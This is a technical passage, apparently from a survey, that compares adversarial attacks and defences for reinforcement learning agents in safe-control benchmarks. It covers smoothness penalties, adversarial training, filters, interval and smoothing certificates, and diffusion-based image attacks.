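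### A common account of the penalties

Developers often add the smoothness penalty to another defence because the combination works better. Andam and colleagues explain why in their unified account of these methods. They bound the reward that an agent loses under the strongest attack, $J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$, separately for SA-Reg, WocaR-RL and Radial, a third method that trains the policy on a pessimistic version of its usual loss. For WocaR-RL, the bound is

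$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big] + \frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big].$$

Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the agent's behaviour under the strongest attack, and $A^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}$ is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better than average it is if the attack continues. WocaR-RL reduces the first term. The second contains the total variation distance that SA-Reg penalises, and a similar term appears in the bound for Radial. Training with WocaR-RL or Radial alone leaves the second term uncontrolled.

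The experiments support this account. On Walker2d, an agent trained with WocaR-RL alone earned 6,403 without an attack but only 185 under the strongest one. An agent trained with the smoothness penalty alone did little better, earning 6,129 and 401. An agent trained with both earned 4,800 without an attack and 4,444 under the strongest. On Hopper, however, even the agent trained with both fell from 3,147 to 1,151.

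Like the theorem behind MAD, the bound is too loose to certify any of these agents. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a first term of zero, it is informative only when the average distance is below 0.5%.

Andam and colleagues also adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it while the estimated loss exceeds a chosen tolerance and lowering it otherwise. This saves developers from searching for a good weight, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss will stay within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, one version of the method produced a HalfCheetah agent that earned only 888 under Robust Sarsa, compared with 4,680 for the same version with a tolerance of 20%. For each method, Andam and colleagues reported whichever fully tested agent did best under attack, so a newly trained agent may well do worse.

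### Two tests with opposite rankings

Liu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training protects a safety constraint but smoothness penalties do not. Fan and colleagues built their own attack from recordings, used it to test agents that Liu and colleagues had released, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The table gives mean safety costs on Car-Circle, with the attack used in training named in brackets. The reward column and the first three attacks come from Liu and colleagues.

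| Agent | Reward, no attack | Maximum-cost, 0.05 | Maximum-reward, 0.05 | MAD, 0.05 | Attack from recordings, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 447 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 4.9 | 96.8 |
| Adversarial training (maximum-cost) | 270 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial training (maximum-reward) | 275 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.08 | 66.6 |
| Smoothness penalty (MAD) | 436 | 126.3 | 94.2 | 17.4 | 56.1 |
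| Smoothness penalty (maximum-cost) | 439 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

The second and last rows show the reversal most clearly. Under the maximum-cost attack, the adversarially trained agents had a cost of 1.4 and the agents with the smoothness penalty had a cost of 91.1. Under the attack from recordings, the costs were 65.1 and 0.8, respectively.

One reason is that the maximum-cost attack uses the agent's own safety critic, while the attack from recordings uses a surrogate. The surrogate may respond to false observations quite differently from an agent trained with a smoothness penalty. When Fan and colleagues attacked the agent with a cost of 0.8 using its own gradients instead of the surrogate's, its cost rose to 7.5, above the limit of 5.

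The budgets differ too. Liu and colleagues list a training budget of 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone. If the released agents were trained with these settings, a test at 0.10 uses twice the car's training budget and four times the drone's. Fan and colleagues also ran tests at 0.05 and 0.20, but their table of defended agents covers only 0.10. A cost of 65.1 refutes a claim that this agent stays within a limit of 5 at a budget of 0.10, but not the same claim at 0.05.

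The number of agents tested also matters. Liu and colleagues averaged each figure over five agents. Fan and colleagues tested one released agent per defence, for 50 episodes, so we can infer little from their figures about how much agents trained in the same way vary.

The low cost of 0.8 is especially weak evidence of safety. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 91.1 with a standard deviation of 16.8. If these figures cover every episode of all five agents, no agent could have had a mean below about 57, because that would have made the standard deviation larger. If the released agent is one of those five, the older attack caused it a mean cost of at least about 57 at half the budget, and the strongest attack at the full budget of 0.10 must be at least as harmful.

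The two rankings therefore don't contradict each other, and neither shows which defence is better. They show that a defended agent can look safe under one strong attack and fail under another. The ranking had already reversed in the first set of experiments, where MAD caused a cost of 4.4 in the adversarially trained agents and 0.04 in those with the smoothness penalty.

On Drone-Run, the attack from recordings caused a cost of 65.6 in the undefended drone and between 108 and 259 in the three agents trained on attacks or noise. The surrogate was probably a poor match for the undefended drone, so this difference does not prove that the training made the drones less safe.

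Adversarial training would have looked much more effective if tested with random noise. On Car-Circle, noise at the same budget caused a cost of 48 in the undefended agent and between 0.1 and 15 in the agents trained on attacks or noise. Attacks built from recordings of other agents are also worth trying. Those built from recordings of undefended agents beat random noise in 40 of 54 combinations of defended agent and budget. Against three of the nine adversarially trained agents, they worked better at every budget than attacks built from the agents' own recordings.

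### The guarantee for adversarial training

Liu and colleagues also offer a guarantee that if an agent's cost stays within the limit under the maximum-cost attacker, it stays within the limit under every attacker with the same budget. This holds because, by definition, none of those attackers can cause more cost.

The guarantee requires an exact solution to the attacker's problem over the whole episode. The attack that Liu and colleagues ran only approximates that solution, one decision at a time.

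Their own results show that it missed stronger attacks. Agents trained against the maximum-cost attack kept their mean cost below 5 under that attack in all six tasks. Under the maximum-reward attack at the same budget, their cost exceeded 5 in five of the six:

| Task | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 | 5.3 |
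| Car-Circle | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 1.9 | 9.0 |

Discounting does not explain the discrepancy, although the theory concerns discounted cost and the table gives undiscounted cost. On Car-Circle, discounting leaves the last of 300 steps with 22% of its weight, so an undiscounted cost of 9.0 is at least 2.0 after discounting. The maximum-cost attack caused less than that even without discounting.

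A developer can use the guarantee only with a provably optimal attack, such as those Gross and colleagues computed exactly for small problems. With any other attack, the result is only test evidence about that attack. Training against the maximum-reward attack gave the better result on Car-Circle. The agents' mean cost stayed below 5 under all five attacks in the study and under three mixtures of the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, but the agents still failed at twice the budget.

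### The price in reward

Adversarial training reduced reward even without an attack. For agents trained against the maximum-cost attack, the loss ranged from 10% on Car-Run to 56% on Drone-Circle, with a 40% loss on Car-Circle. Smoothness penalties often had a smaller effect on reward, but not always. Fan and colleagues report that on Drone-Run, the lower cost under attack came with a reward of 553 without an attack, compared with 1,137 for the undefended agent.

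Some of the extra safety may come from slower or more cautious behaviour. The slower FOCOPS agents on Car-Run had no special defence against attacks, but their lower speed kept them far enough from the speed limit to stay safe at attack budgets up to 0.10. Their reward without an attack was 721 to 794, which is 7% to 15% below the 853 earned by the agent that Fan and colleagues attacked in their main experiment.

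A tester can check how much of a defence's benefit comes from caution by comparing the defended agent with an undefended one trained to a stricter speed limit. If both earn the same reward and resist attacks equally well, the defensive training has added little. Caution can also reduce how much reward a defence gives up. On Car-Circle, undefended FOCOPS agents earned a reward of 304 and had a safety cost of 48.9 under the maximum-reward attack. After adversarial training against that attack, they earned 306 and had a safety cost of 0.8.

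### Defences outside the policy

A filter checks each command and overrides any that would break a rule. The MetaDrive controller that Fan and colleagues attacked included a filter on speed, but under attack the mean number of speeding steps per episode still rose from 0.01 to 11.93. Testers therefore need to attack the complete controller even when it includes a filter.

An attacker can defeat a filter by falsifying the reading it relies on. Suppose a filter brakes whenever the measured speed exceeds 10 km/h, and an attacker can lower the reading by 0.5 km/h. The car can then travel at 10.5 km/h without triggering the filter. Lowering the threshold to 9.5 km/h closes this gap, provided that the reading is never wrong by more than 0.5 km/h and the brakes act before the car gains another 0.5 km/h. A separate speed sensor that the attacker can't reach would also work. In both cases, the safety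 argument no longer depends on how the neural network responds to false observations.

Filters also complicate the test, because an attack that ignores the filter may use its whole budget on a command that the filter then cancels. Some of the attacks that Fan and colleagues used for comparison followed the policy's gradient and ignored the filter in this way. If the filter has no useful gradient, the tester can use an attacker such as SA-RL, which learns from the outcomes of whole episodes.

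Owners of recordings can try to spoil them for attackers by adding noise or mixing in episodes from a random policy. Fan and colleagues tested five such schemes. On Drone-Circle, the cost caused by the attack fell in 14 of 15 conditions, to between 15% and 70% of its usual value. On Drone-Run, the altered recordings sometimes strengthened the attack, raising the cost to up to 25 times its usual value. The altered recordings were also less useful to honest researchers. Agents that learned Drone-Circle by imitation earned between −6 and 387 from them, compared with 740 from clean recordings.

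### Proving that a decision cannot change

A search for attacks can miss one, whereas a certificate covers every change the attacker is permitted to make. Interval bounds are the simplest way to obtain a certificate. They replace each input with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculate the range of possible outputs.

The two-input policy from earlier has weights $w = (2,-3)$ and steers left when its score is positive. In the state $(0.10, 0.05)$ the score is 0.05. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the first input lies between $0.10-\epsilon$ and $0.10+\epsilon$, and the second between $0.05-\epsilon$ and $0.05+\epsilon$. The lowest possible score combines the lowest first input with the highest second input:

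$$2(0.10-\epsilon) - 3(0.05+\epsilon) = 0.05 - 5\epsilon.$$

The lowest score is positive whenever $\epsilon$ is below 0.01, which proves that no attack within that budget can make the agent steer right. At $\epsilon = 0.02$ the lowest score is $-0.05$, so the proof fails, and the attack found earlier changes the decision.

The interval is exact for a single linear score, but in a deep network the method passes intervals through one layer after another and ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units both equal $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but interval bounds allow anything from $-1$ to 1. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists. Other methods, such as CROWN, account for some of these dependencies and usually give tighter bounds, but they require more computation. WocaR-RL, Radial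 and Advis all use bounds of this general kind during training, but training with them does not certify the finished agent.

A certificate for one decision also doesn't prove that the agent will stay in the safe region. It holds in only one state. In the nearby state $(0.10, 0.06)$, the same policy has a score of 0.02 and a proof only for budgets below 0.004. The certificate also proves only that an attack within the budget can't change the action, so a policy that drives off the road without an attack can still be certified.

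Separate proofs for each decision combine into a proof for a whole episode if the starting state is fixed and neither the simulator nor the policy has any randomness. If the attack can't change the first action, it can't change the second state. If it can't change the action there either, the third state is also fixed, and so on. A tester who certifies every decision along a safe run without the attack has therefore proved that the attack can't alter that run.

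If the starting state is random, the proof has to cover every state the agent might reach. When commands are continuous, an attack can almost always change the action somewhat, so the analysis has to follow a growing set of possible positions. In the earlier example, false readings shift the car by 0.01 at each step, and after 200 steps a simple analysis can no longer rule out a violation. Proving safety for longer requires accounting for how the policy steers back.

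### Certificates from added noise

Interval bounds become too loose to be useful for many large networks. Policy smoothing adds random noise to each observation and averages the results, which avoids the need to analyse the network. The average can change only gradually as the observation moves, even if the original network's output changes sharply.

*CROP* (2021), a framework for certifying robust policies, applies this to agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value. It averages the Q-values under normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the chosen action cannot change as long as the attacker's change is shorter than

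$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $q_1 = 0.8$, $q_2 = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the radius is 0.027. This limits the overall length of the change. If an attacker can shift each of 30 coordinates separately, the certificate covers only about 0.005 per coordinate. The averages come from random samples, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

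CROP can also give a lower bound on the reward of a whole episode, but a bound on reward doesn't limit safety cost. In the earlier example, cruising earned 1 and speeding earned 1.5. Even if we prove that the attacked car earns at least 0.9 on average, it could still speed in every episode.

The same idea can produce a proof about safety if the tester certifies the right event. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended smoothing to attackers who adapt during an episode. Suppose an agent that always runs with the added noise finishes an episode without a violation with probability $p$. If $B$ limits the combined length of all the attacker's changes in the episode, then

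$$\Pr(\text{no violation under attack}) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the attacked agent avoids violations with probability at least 95% if $B$ is at most 0.034. An attacker who spreads this evenly over 300 steps and ten coordinates can change each reading by only 0.0006, about an eightieth of the 0.05 allowed in the Car-Run claim. If every reading changes by the full 0.05, the guaranteed probability of avoiding violations is practically zero.

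More noise would increase the certified budget but make the agent less accurate. The undefended Car-Run agents already broke their limit under uniform noise of up to 0.05, so an agent would have to train with the noise before $p$ could be close to 0.99.

### Changes that a small budget leaves out

Tests and proofs that allow only small changes to an agent's input don't cover larger ones, and a realistic change to a camera image can be far larger. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, rotated and shifted images, among other simple changes that don't depend on the agent's weights. Agents with ordinary training coped with these changes better than agents with state-of-the-art adversarial training. Adversarial training may therefore protect an agent against small calculated changes while making it more vulnerable to other kinds.

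Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind PA-AD, argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that many defences look strong only because attacks with a limit on each pixel can barely change what an image means. In one of their driving scenes, a PGD attack that could change every pixel by up to 15 of 255 brightness levels covered the picture in visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were.

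The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model trained on images from ordinary episodes. At each step, the model generates a plausible next image from the recent ones. The attack steers the generation towards images that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained to compress and rebuild normal images, helps keep the result realistic.

One version of the attack, SHIFT-O, follows the true history and might remove a pedestrian from the agent's view of a crossing. Another, SHIFT-I, shows the agent a consistent but imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. Either could make the car keep driving when it should brake.

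A larger pixel budget doesn't deal with this objection. Removing a pedestrian who covers 1% of the image might change those pixels by half the brightness range. A budget that allows such a change at every pixel also lets the attacker turn most of the image into nonsense. Sun and colleagues instead ask whether an image is close to one that the environment could produce, and whether it could follow from what the agent has already seen. They use learned approximations because both conditions are hard to check exactly.

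In the reported experiments, SHIFT lowered reward by more than 50% in various environments and broke every defence tested. These included defences that use their own diffusion model to reconstruct the true image, which had withstood earlier attacks even with large perturbation budgets. Removing noise doesn't help against SHIFT because its false images contain none. These results concern lost reward, not safety violations.

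Defenders can reply that a limit on each reading is a reasonable model of sensor error, one of the threats Liu and colleagues had in mind, and that a failure outside the limit does not refute a claim made within it. Sun and colleagues also assume a very powerful attacker, who knows the policy and its defences, can practise in a clean copy of the environment, and sees the true state throughout the attack. They found that diffusion-based defences could undo rotations and shifts or that people would notice them. This addresses the concern about a hidden attacker, but a camera that has slipped by three degrees is dangerous whether or not anyone notices the tilt in its images.

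No policy can solve the problem alone if an attacker can make an occupied crossing look exactly like an empty one. A policy that relies on that image must treat both crossings the same way, so it either drives on when someone is there or stops at every empty crossing. More robust training can't restore the missing information, but a second sensor that the attacker can't alter could.
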